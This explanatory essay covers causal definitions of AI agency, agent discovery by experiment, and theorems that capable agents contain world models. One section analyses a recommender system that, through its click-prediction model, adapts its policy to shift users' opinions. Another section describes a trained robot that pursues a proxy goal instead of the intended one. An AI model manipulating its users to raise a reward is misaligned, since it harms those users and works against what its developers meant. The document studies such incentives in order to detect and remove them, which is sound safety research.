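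The reply works for the mouse, which faces the same situation many times, but less well for a person deciding whether to emigrate. Another reader of Kenton and colleagues pointed out that people can also rethink a policy after a single event. An ordinary variable would then affect a mechanism variable within the same round. This can't happen in the mouse example, which assumes that the mouse learns only from earlier runs. Kenton and colleagues note that an experimenter can tell a person about a change, so experiments on people need not rely on repetition. But the experimenter would still have to decide which of the person's responses count as changes of policy.

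Garrabrant had already described agents in terms of backward causation in *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay offers "agency is time travel" as a short definition, because an agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action. Kenton and colleagues say their own definition closely matches this idea.

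If someone moves the cheese just once without the mouse knowing, the consequence of going right changes but the mouse still goes right. The actual consequence therefore can't be the cause of the mouse's choice. Garrabrant's solution places an abstract model of the consequences before the choice, and the consequences themselves after it. He treats Newcomb's problem similarly. In this puzzle, a predictor fills some boxes according to what it expects a person to choose, and the person then chooses. Garrabrant would place an abstract model of the person's choice before the filling of the boxes.

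He does not think Pearl's framework can express this yet. An abstract variable is a function of the detailed variable it summarises, so the arrow would naturally run from the detailed variable to the abstract one, but in his examples the abstract variable has to come first. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the mouse's model of its world out of the graph. Their arrow from cheese placement to policy means that the policy would change if the cheese placement did, whatever process in the mouse produces the change.

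When a mechanised causal graph contains two agents, the arrows between mechanism variables can form a loop, because each agent's policy can have an arrow to the other's. Episode 9 of AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, gives the example of chess, where a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences what the opponent does. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanism variables but not among ordinary variables. Equations that form a loop may have no solution, one solution or several. In a game, the solutions correspond to equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing policy alone.

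### Why agents break the principle of independent mechanisms

Many methods in causal research assume there are no arrows between mechanisms. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, calls this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It says that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another.

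Schölkopf's example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physical process that makes higher places colder is much the same in both. A researcher who has learned from Austrian data how temperature depends on altitude can therefore apply the result in Switzerland. A rule that predicts altitude from temperature would not carry over as well because it depends on how many high and low stations each country has. Schölkopf also expects that a small change in the world will usually affect only a few mechanisms, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls the sparse mechanism shift principle.

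The mouse violates both parts of the principle. Moving the cheese also changes the policy, so two of the three mechanisms change when the experimenter intervenes on only one. The policy also carries information about the other mechanisms. Someone who knows that the mouse usually ends up where it intends, and who sees it always go right, can infer that the cheese is usually on the right.

Predictions that rely on the principle can therefore go wrong. If the cheese were moved, the mouse's success rate would return to 70% after a short period of learning, but someone who assumed that its policy stayed fixed would predict a drop from 70% to 30%. Similarly, an economist who knew a firm's pricing rule and assumed it was fixed would mispredict what happened when customers became more sensitive to price.

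The assumption can also mislead someone trying to discover causes. Suppose a researcher records only which way the mouse chooses to go and whether it gets the cheese, and doesn't know that the cheese moved halfway through the study. Leaving aside the time it takes to learn, the mouse goes right in the first half and left in the second, and succeeds 70% of the time in both. A researcher who assumes that only the mouse's habit changed would infer that its choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, when in fact the choice changed its chance of getting the cheese by 40 percentage points throughout.

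Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's policy and for any mechanism relevant to that policy, and Hammond and colleagues find that it also fails in game-theoretic models. This matters because the principle has become a standard assumption in causal machine learning. For example, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of methods for learning causal variables from data, holds that a causal representation should consist of independent mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues expect the assumption to cause problems with sociological data and with data from AI systems still learning by trial and error.

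Kenton and colleagues also state that the principle limits researchers to systems without agents, which seems too broad. In the mouse's world, the only arrows between mechanisms lead into the policy, so the ice and the cheese do not respond to each other. A researcher could still safely assume that moving the cheese leaves the ice unchanged. Kenton and colleagues keep a weaker form of the principle, under which terminal edges can enter only the mechanisms of decisions. They hope that experiments can reveal which mechanisms respond to others, so that researchers can apply the full principle only where it holds.

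## Can experiments find the agents in a system?

In the mouse example, the experimenter already suspected that the mouse was an agent and that it wanted cheese. Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding agents that doesn't require such a suspicion. The experimenter lists some variables, labels each one as an ordinary variable or a mechanism variable, and runs experiments on all of them. The result is a game graph that shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each decision or utility belongs to.

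### From experiments to a game graph

The experimenter first finds the arrows with a method called leave-one-out discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, they fix every variable except V and then change only W. If this changes the probabilities for V under any setting of the other variables, they draw an arrow. They repeat the test for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables.

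Fixing the other variables removes indirect effects. The mouse's choice normally affects whether it gets the cheese. But if the experimenter puts the mouse on the right whichever way it chose to go, its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from the choice to the cheese.

The procedure returns an error if an ordinary variable affects a mechanism variable, or if an ordinary variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it. A person who rethinks their policy after a single event would trigger this error if the event was one of the ordinary variables. The procedure can't analyse such a person, but it doesn't give a wrong answer about them.

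The experimenter then makes the same two cuts as in the mouse example to check which arrows between mechanism variables are terminal edges. They may have to repeat the cuts in many settings of the other mechanisms, because a single response can be enough to add or remove the terminal label.

The labels determine the game graph. As before, a variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves it, and a chance node otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the arrows point. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

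In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a learning system makes two decisions, and a human may override either one. The policies for both decisions respond to the mechanism of the same utility, so both decisions belong to one agent. The policies also respond to the human's rule for overriding, but the arrows from that rule to the policies are not terminal, because overriding matters to the system only through its effect on what happens next. An earlier diagram of this system showed the policy as an ordinary node with an arrow from the override, which wrongly suggested that the system could observe the override before acting. The mechanised causal graph shows that the system can adapt to how the human usually overrides it without knowing what the human will do this time.

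### Why the procedure works

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. If one links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. Each group contains at least one decision and one utility. (A link doesn't count if it runs through another of the agent's utilities.)
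2. Agents choose the best available policy in every situation, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, in a way that the agents can learn about.

The mouse example shows why the procedure finds every real decision. Under the first assumption, a decision can affect some utility of the agent who makes it. The experimenter makes each variable on the path between them copy the one before, which the last assumption allows. For the mouse, this means stopping it from slipping and always putting the cheese on the right. The mouse goes right because that is the best policy. The experimenter then reverses the final step by always putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse goes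 left, so its policy has responded to the cheese placement. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, so the arrow is labelled terminal. The experimenter then cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position. Every policy now does equally well, so the mouse breaks the tie in its usual way wherever the cheese is, and the arrow keeps its label.

The procedure also never labels a chance node as a utility. If the experimenter cuts a chance node off from its effects and fixes all the other mechanisms, changing the node's own mechanism can't affect how well any policy does, so no agent has a reason to respond. The remaining terminal edges run from each utility to those of the same agent's decisions that can affect it. By the first assumption, these edges connect all of an agent's decisions and utilities, and never connect nodes that belong to different agents.

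That assumption is partly for convenience. Suppose a person plays chess and tends a garden, and neither activity affects the other. Experiments on the activities couldn't show whether one agent or two were responsible, so Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases.

The proof that the procedure never mistakes another kind of variable for a decision is very short, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. The proof looks circular if it is meant to show that such edges are a sign of agency. It makes more sense to treat the assumption as part of the definition of a decision. Someone who thinks a market price could have incoming terminal edges without anyone deciding it would have to reject this definition, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

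The theorem assumes that agents always choose the best policy, which is unrealistic for mice and people. Hammond and colleagues let a modeller specify other rules for how agents choose, but the theorem does not cover them. Kenton and colleagues state weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision, although it may then report false ones too. The variables must include a utility or a step on the way to it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to affect its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

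### How many experiments it takes

The mouse's world has three ordinary variables with two values each: its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic rules. The mouse's policy then has two possible values, left and right. Its position can depend on its choice in four ways: it ends up on the side it chose, on the opposite side, always on the left or always on the right. There are also four rules for how getting the cheese depends on position. To find every arrow into a variable, the experimenter may have to set the other five variables in every possible combination:

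| Variable that the experimenter leaves free | Combinations of the other five |
|---|---|
| Choice | 128 |
| Position | 128 |
| Getting the cheese | 128 |
| Policy | 128 |
| Rule for position | 64 |
| Rule for getting the cheese | 64 |
| Total | 640 |

The total rises quickly with the number of variables. If the mouse can also notice a smell before choosing, and the smell is either present or absent, the total is 6,656. A fifth variable in the chain raises it to 65,536. The experimenter also has to run each combination many times to estimate probabilities.

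These are worst-case figures. The experimenter can stop testing for an arrow once they find it, and can skip many combinations if they already know that ordinary variables don't affect mechanisms. Sixteen combinations of the two rules would then be enough to show how the mouse's policy depends on the ice and the cheese. The mouse would still have to form a new habit for each combination, so if learning took 100 runs each time, the experiment would need at least 1,600 runs. The experimenter can reuse the same results to label the terminal edges.

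In the comments on a summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the work required grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he had not considered this in detail. His estimate seems to include only the number of pairs of variables to test, while the number of settings to try for each pair can grow exponentially. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, though they usually need further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number. He expected that this would not change whether a system contains any agents, but that it might change how many it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities.

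### A recommender that learns from its users

Kenton and colleagues use their procedure mainly to check diagrams that other researchers have drawn. One comes from Everitt and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a system that recommends posts has an incentive to change its users' opinions. In their first version, the system's utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. The system might therefore get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

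Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to describe this concern. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if it matters to the agent's utility how its decision affects X, apart from the decision's other effects. Formally, the following must hold for every optimal policy:

E[utility if X took the value it would have under decision d | observations] ≠ E[utility | observations]

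On the left, only X responds to the alternative decision d, and the agent's actual decision has all its other effects as usual.

For example, suppose political posts give a user strong opinions and apolitical posts give them mild ones. The user clicks on 80% of political posts if their opinions are strong and 40% if they are mild, and clicks on half of apolitical posts in either case. The best policy is to show political posts, which get clicks 80% of the time. If the user saw the same political posts but had the mild opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, they would click on only 40% of them. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

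Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. The mouse's position is on such a path. A variable that the agent affects only as a side effect is not, so it carries no incentive. The path shows only that an incentive is possible, because whether it exists also depends on the numbers. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper, separates these incentives from intentions. An intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether control over a variable would make a difference to an optimal policy.

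Everitt and colleagues proposed removing the incentive to change opinions by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still affect the user's later opinions, but the diagram would have no path from those opinions to the system's utility, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on them.

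Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on how developers built the user model. Developers commonly train such models on records of users' past clicks. Suppose that seeing angry posts makes users more likely to click on others. The records will reflect this, the model will predict more clicks for angry posts, and the recommender will show more of them. If users instead lost interest after seeing angry posts, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy.

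In the mechanised causal graph, this appears as a path between mechanism variables: how users' opinions respond to posts → how the system predicts clicks → the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender is influencing its users in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how its posts change them. It can do this without representing anyone's opinions, since it only has to learn which posts have high predicted clicks.

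Everitt and colleagues anticipated the problem. They warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. With such a model, changing how opinions respond to posts would not change the predictions, and the path would disappear. But the ordinary diagram is the same for both ways of training the model, so it cannot show whether the system is safe.

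The information is missing because the mechanism for predicted clicks responds to another mechanism even though predicted clicks are not a decision. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for turning a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph, but it cannot recover arrows of this kind. They conclude that researchers can trust an incentive analysis based on an ordinary diagram only when no arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. Their procedure also corrects a diagram of an actor-critic system that counted only one of its two components as an agent. In such a system, one component chooses actions and the other evaluates them.

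### Cases where the procedure miscounts agents

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases in which their procedure gives the wrong game graph, both of which break the first assumption. In one, a human and a robot work together towards the same utility. The human knows what they want, while the robot has to work it out by watching them. Each makes two decisions. All four have terminal edges from the mechanism of the shared utility, so the procedure assigns them to a single agent.

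Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are correct in this case and the mistake comes from the rule for grouping decisions. They suggest that a better rule might depend on what each agent can remember. If one agent had made all four decisions, it would have known what the human wanted when making the human's decisions and forgotten it when making the robot's.

This problem can also arise with agents that don't cooperate. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with opposite wishes about the number of bicycles. If that number were the only variable in the model that either agent cared about, both would have terminal edges from that variable's mechanism, and the procedure would merge them into one agent. Giving each agent its own utility function would keep them separate in theory, but an experimenter would still have to discover those functions.

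In the other case, an agent's decision doesn't affect its own utility directly. Suppose a shopkeeper wants drivers to stop blocking her gate. Each morning she decides whether to call a traffic warden, and a driver decides whether to park there without knowing whether she has called. The warden fines the driver but doesn't move the car, so calling doesn't clear the gate that day. But if drivers know she calls often, they will park elsewhere. Her policy therefore affects her utility by changing the drivers' policies, even though her decision has no effect on it.

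The procedure does not identify the shopkeeper as an agent. It tests whether her policy responds to a change in some mechanism while holding the drivers' policies fixed, and with those fixed she has nothing to gain from calling. It therefore labels both her decision and her utility as chance nodes. It would identify the driver as an agent, because his decision to park affects whether he gets a fine.

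This is a serious limitation because threats, promises and reputations often work the same way. The arrows between the mechanisms show that the shopkeeper's policy affects what she wants, but the rules for labelling nodes don't use this information. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit such effects and how to extend the procedure to them.

### Whether anyone could run the experiments

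Before any experiment, someone has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Carey objected that physical systems are not already divided into mechanisms and other variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) illustrates the objection with two models of the mouse that have the same causal structure. Only one of them labels some variables as mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in that model.

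Everitt's reply about repeated games doesn't remove the need to label variables as ordinary or as mechanisms. An experimenter who lists the cheese placement and the mouse's habit as ordinary variables can still find that one affects the other, but the procedure identifies agents only from the arrows between mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids these labels by testing how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

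The same paper calls Kenton and colleagues' algorithm theoretical rather than practical. They say it could be useful where experiments are cheap, as in software simulations. Experiments on people and firms are much harder. To study a firm's pricing, for example, an experimenter would need to change how customers respond to prices, keep the change in place until the firm had adapted, and repeat this for many combinations of other changes. To stop the price from affecting anything, the experimenter would need customers whose choices didn't depend on it.

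When asked about practicality, Everitt said that the work's main value is conceptual. "Whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant," he wrote in the comments on the summary. After another reader pointed out that the paper itself mentions real systems and empirical data, he said that he had put this slightly too strongly. He explained that it matters that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this makes claims about agents more precise even if nobody runs the experiments. The paper's abstract also became more cautious. The original included an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, and the version in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

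The recommender example supports Everitt's view. Asking what would happen if users reacted differently was enough to expose an ambiguity in the diagram, without any experiments on users. But this worked because the researchers knew how developers train models of users. Someone faced with an unfamiliar system can't run the experiment in their head, because they don't know how the system would respond.

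Finding agents from records of their ordinary behaviour would avoid the practical difficulties. Kenton and colleagues leave this to future work, and the method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* doesn't do it either, because it requires running different policies in the system's environment. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, studies the reverse problem of when one can learn a causal model of the world from an agent.

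Records alone are unlikely to reveal the agents in a system if its mechanisms never change. Mr Jones and his rain sensor could produce identical records for years while the same grass grew on both lawns. If someone happened to replant the lawns with the desert species, the records would start to differ, because only Mr Jones would stop watering. To conclude that he was responding to the new grass, a researcher would have to know when the replanting happened and be confident that nothing else relevant, such as the price of water, changed at the same time.

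## Is a system still an agent after it has stopped learning?

Unlike the mouse, which can form a new habit when the cheese moves, a thermostat can't change its policy. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat's policy doesn't adapt to the new effect of its action, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a finished thermostat isn't an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. During training, the program would learn a different policy if its actions had different effects. Developers then usually fix its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the policy stops changing.

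Calling a chess program an agent while it is learning but not afterwards seems backwards. Most people would be more likely to call it an agent once it plays well.

### Agency that comes from the maker

Kenton and colleagues respond by counting the process that created a system as part of the system. If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was hot. The thermostat and its creation process would therefore have adapted, so together they count as an agent. Together, a trained policy and its training also count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals the important fact that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

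The wider view does explain why the thermostat responds to cold by switching the heater on and not off. It does so because of what heaters do and what the designers wanted, not because of anything in the thermostat's own parts. In the comments on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt used the same reasoning to answer Carey's question about the spinal reflex. He replied that evolution would have produced another reflex under other conditions, and that the existing one is therefore the result of "an agentic decision by evolution". He contrasted such cases with what he called proper agents, which can adapt by themselves. Humans are proper agents because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant that fights for its queen probably isn't one.

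Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems. Counting a thermostat and the history of its design as a single object requires an unusual view, in which objects extend through time and any collection of objects is itself an object. There is also a practical difficulty, because an experimenter can retrain a program in an altered environment to see whether it learns something else, but cannot rerun the evolution of a reflex.

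A more serious problem is that developers and the system they train may pursue different goals. Suppose developers train a robot mouse in a room where the cheese always lies under a lamp, and the robot learns to go to the lamp. If they had put the cheese elsewhere during training, the robot would have learned to go elsewhere, so the experiments would identify getting the cheese as the utility of the robot and its training together. But the finished robot goes to the lamp whether or not there is any cheese, so anyone who wants to predict its behavior needs to know about the lamp.

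### Fixed rules that adapt

Some finished systems are much more flexible than a thermostat, which makes it harder to deny that they are agents. Suppose a robot can see the cheese before it chooses, and always steps towards it. Moving the cheese changes the robot's action but not its policy, just as a dry day changes what Mr Jones does but not the rule he follows. But if someone reverses the effect of the ice, the robot will still step towards the cheese, and will slide the wrong way three times out of four.

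A robot with a memory can deal with this as well. Suppose it can't see the cheese and follows a fixed rule: repeat the last choice if it led to cheese, and otherwise try the other side. With the original ice and cheese, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. The robot therefore abandons the right after 30% of its tries there and abandons the left after 70%, and in the long run it goes right 70% of the time. Its success rate is

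0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If someone then moves the cheese or reverses the ice, the robot soon goes left 70% of the time and still succeeds in 58% of its tries. If a robot always went right, its success rate would fall from 70% to 30%.

Whether this robot counts as an agent depends on what we call its policy. If the policy is the whole rule, it never changes, and the robot is like the thermostat. If each try is a separate round, as in the repeated game with the mouse, an experimenter can measure how often the robot goes right and will find that this frequency responds to the cheese. As with the mouse, the response disappears when the ice sends the robot left or right at random. Carey's objection applies fully here, because the answer depends only on which variables are classed as mechanisms.

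A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still change its plan when a user mentions halfway through a task that a command now does the opposite of what it did before. Fixed parameters don't seem a good reason to count this for less than a firm's change of price. Kenton and colleagues claim only that trained policies "in general" aren't agents, which leaves room for exceptions. It seems better to ask whether a system's behaviour adapts over the period of interest than whether its parameters do.

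### What a system must know to adapt at once

The robot with a memory has to fail before it changes sides. By contrast, a system that responds correctly to a change on its first try, without retraining, must rely on what it already knows. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

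They consider a system that makes one decision and receives one utility. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, including all their common causes, and the system may be unable to observe most of them. A change σ can fix a variable at some value or transform its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding two or swapping on and off. It can also be a lottery over several such changes. The system receives a description of σ and returns a policy π_σ. Regret is the expected utility that the system loses by not using the best policy, and it must stay below some bound δ for every change:

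E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy for σ] − δ, with both sides calculated in the changed environment

Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the task is what they call unmediated, meaning that the decision affects the utility only directly, not through the environment. The second is that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise a system could do well everywhere without knowing anything.

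The proof uses the system's decisions as measurements. Take the garden in which the sprinkler runs 30% of the time and the grass, which is always green when the sprinkler is on, is green 30% of the time when it is off. A forecaster who can't see the garden scores one point for guessing correctly whether the grass is green. An experimenter who doesn't know the probabilities announces that somebody has turned the sprinkler off with probability m, and has otherwise painted the grass green. The probability of green grass is then

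0.3m + (1 − m) = 1 − 0.7m

A good forecaster guesses green when m is small and brown when m is large, and switches where the two are equally likely, at m = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.714. The experimenter can find this point by trying different values of m, then use it to calculate that the probability of green grass with the sprinkler off is 1 − 0.5 / 0.714, or 0.30.

The experimenter can repeat the procedure with the sprinkler on, this time using brown paint. The guess now switches at m = 0.5, which shows that the grass is always green when the sprinkler is on. Since the two results differ, the sprinkler must affect the grass. If the experimenter leaves the sprinkler alone, the same method gives a 51% chance of green grass, so the sprinkler runs 30% of the time. In the other garden, where green grass causes the sprinkler to run, forcing the sprinkler on or off would leave the chance at 51%. The forecaster's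 guesses distinguish the two gardens, which nobody could do by observation alone.

The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, one variable at a time, until it has recovered the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. It succeeds in "almost all" environments. The exceptions are environments whose numbers are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

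A less careful forecaster gives a less exact answer. If δ = 0.05, either guess is acceptable when the chance of green grass is between 47.5% and 52.5%, so the experimenter might put the 30% figure anywhere from 26% to 33%. Richens and Everitt prove that the errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and that the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. Conversely, they prove that anyone with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for each of these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables.

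Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor must assess their risks without first trying out random decisions. To do this well under many such changes, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem does not require π_σ to come from further learning. A program with fixed parameters could take the description of the change as another input and return a suitable action. Richens and Everitt adopt Kenton and colleagues' definition but word it in terms of what a system would do if it knew about the change. A fixed program that responds to such descriptions fits this wording.

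The fit is imperfect because the 2024 theorem leaves out the mouse and the thermostat, which achieve their goals only by changing the world. The adaptation definition is mainly about systems like these. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such systems, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a factory robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products.

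Another difficulty is that somebody has to tell the system about each change. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, since real agents have to discover changes through their senses. One of the researchers behind the theorem agreed in a comment, but pointed out that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so any system that manages it must have the same knowledge. This is correct, but it shows only what such a system would know, and there may be few such systems. A forecaster who can't see the garden and hears nothing about the paint can't adapt. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that does better with partial information by keeping a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the changes that may have occurred, and choosing its actions accordingly.

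### Reading a probability from a choice of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent given different goals in a fixed world, whereas the forecaster has one goal in a changing world. The fixed world has a finite number of states, and the probability of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action. The agent can see the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model, in this paper, is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

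A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth N, in the sense that

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

Here δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

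Suppose a robot mouse accepts instructions and can walk back to the middle square after each move. When it chooses right, it ends up on the right with probability 0.75, and the experimenter wants to discover this number. The experimenter tells the robot to achieve either of two goals:

- Step left first. Then choose right ten times from the middle, and end up on the right more than k times.
- Step right first. Then choose right ten times from the middle, and end up on the right at most k times.

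The first step has no other purpose than to show which goal the robot is pursuing. The number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution, so the chances of achieving each goal are as follows:

| k | More than k successes | At most k successes | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78% | 22% | Left |
| 7 | 53% | 47% | Left |
| 8 | 24% | 76% | Right |
| 9 | 6% | 94% | Right |

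The robot's first step switches from left to right at k = 8, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability of success by subtracting one half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. The estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because a robot would switch at 8 for any probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 75, which would narrow the range to about 0.744 to 0.754.

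The method tolerates some mistakes. A robot with a failure rate of 20% might already switch at k = 7, where the two goals are almost equally good, but it could not switch at 6 or wait until 9. For any failure rate below 1, the error satisfies

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)))

where p is the true probability. Ten attempts need a goal of depth 21, and with no failures the formula guarantees an error of at most 14 percentage points. A hundred attempts reduce this to about 4. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it stays competent at long enough goals. The model can still leave out rare events, because the error may be large compared with a very small probability.

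The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that it chooses well between the two goals. Choosing well almost amounts to answering a question about the ice, which makes the result less surprising. But the proof doesn't require the agent to be good at everything, because a small set of such choices is enough to recover each probability.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are competent only at immediate goals. If the experimenter tells the robot to be on the right after its next move, it will choose right whether this works 55% or 95% of the time, as long as going left works less often. The robot only needs to know which action is better, not by how much, and the experimenter has no long sequence of attempts to learn more from. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent can have a policy that reveals nothing useful about any transition probability.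 For the same reason, a thermostat that responds only to the current temperature doesn't need a world model.

Richens and colleagues tested whether the method works without the theorem's guarantee, using a program in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the program on records of random behaviour of different lengths. However long the records were, the program failed completely at some goals, so the theorem set no limit on the method's error. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the depth of goals at which the program was competent on average.

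Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, and requires competence at fewer goals. Because general agents don't perform equally well at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. An agent that is reliable at those goals reveals that part of its world model, even if it is incompetent elsewhere.

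A world model of this kind doesn't make a system adapt. If someone secretly reverses the ice after training, a robot with fixed parameters and no useful memory will keep choosing as if the probability were still 0.75. It can pursue a huge number of goals in the old world and still fail Kenton and colleagues' test. According to Richens and colleagues, coping with changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two dials on a machine always move together. To plan its actions, a system needs only the probability of each pair of readings after each action. If someone jams one of the dials, the system also needs to know which dial drives the other.

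A fixed policy can therefore be competent at many goals without adapting when the effects of its actions change. Someone who still considers the robot an agent can point to its competence, but would need a definition that doesn't depend on adaptation.

### Whether the system uses the model

Conant and Ashby also tried to derive knowledge from successful control, arguing in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and Everitt, the 1970 proof shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Such a regulator could give the same response to every state, which hardly amounts to a model. The newer theorems are much stronger because they recover actual probabilities. But even if an observer can recover a model from a system, that doesn't show that the system uses one.

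Suppose an engineer who knows about the ice works out the robot's best move for every goal and situation in the test and stores the moves in a table. The experimenter will still recover the 0.75 by questioning the robot, although the robot only looks up moves and the engineer did all the calculations with that number. The robot's knowledge of the ice comes from its maker, much as the thermostat's agency does.

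*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the existence of a world model is a claim about a system's internal structure, while the 2024 theorem concerns only behaviour. Economists can similarly work out a utility function from someone's bets without showing that the person calculates with one. The causal model recovered from a system's behaviour also depends on which variables the experimenter asks about. Questions about sodium intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries would produce one causal graph, and questions about diet, heart risk and life expectancy another. The post suggests treating each graph as the causal beliefs that the system's behaviour implies, given those variables.

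Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean that the agent has learned a causal model. The table would count as understanding in this sense, which is weaker than the usual one. Richens and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. "Contain" in their title fits this result better than "need" in the conference version, *General agents need world models*.

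How much the distinction matters depends on what the model is for. Richens and colleagues hope to extract models from capable systems and use them to check whether plans are safe. For that purpose, an accurate model is useful whether or not the system consults it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes between methods that learn to act directly from demonstrations and methods that first learn to predict the environment. The theorem implies that a system of the first type will also encode these predictions in its policy if it becomes competent at enough long goals.

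Finding out what the system itself believes requires a different assumption. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts competently by the standards of its own world model, the same questions will recover that model, including its mistakes. A robot that planned with a probability of 0.6 would switch at k = 6 instead of 8. But this method assumes that the robot has a model of its own. The questions may also fail to reveal what a system knows, because a system with a good model may plan so badly that its choices don't reflect it.

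Showing that a system uses a model requires experiments on the system's internal workings. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, who examined a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the language model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training.

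## Can agency be measured by degree?

The definition by Kenton and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer, because a system either would adapt its policy or wouldn't. It can't rank a chess program above a thermostat, and it excludes both once their policies are fixed. Other researchers use Dennett's idea that something is an agent if treating it as one helps predict its behaviour. This allows for degrees of agency, because predictions can be better or worse, and a system with a fixed policy can still score well.

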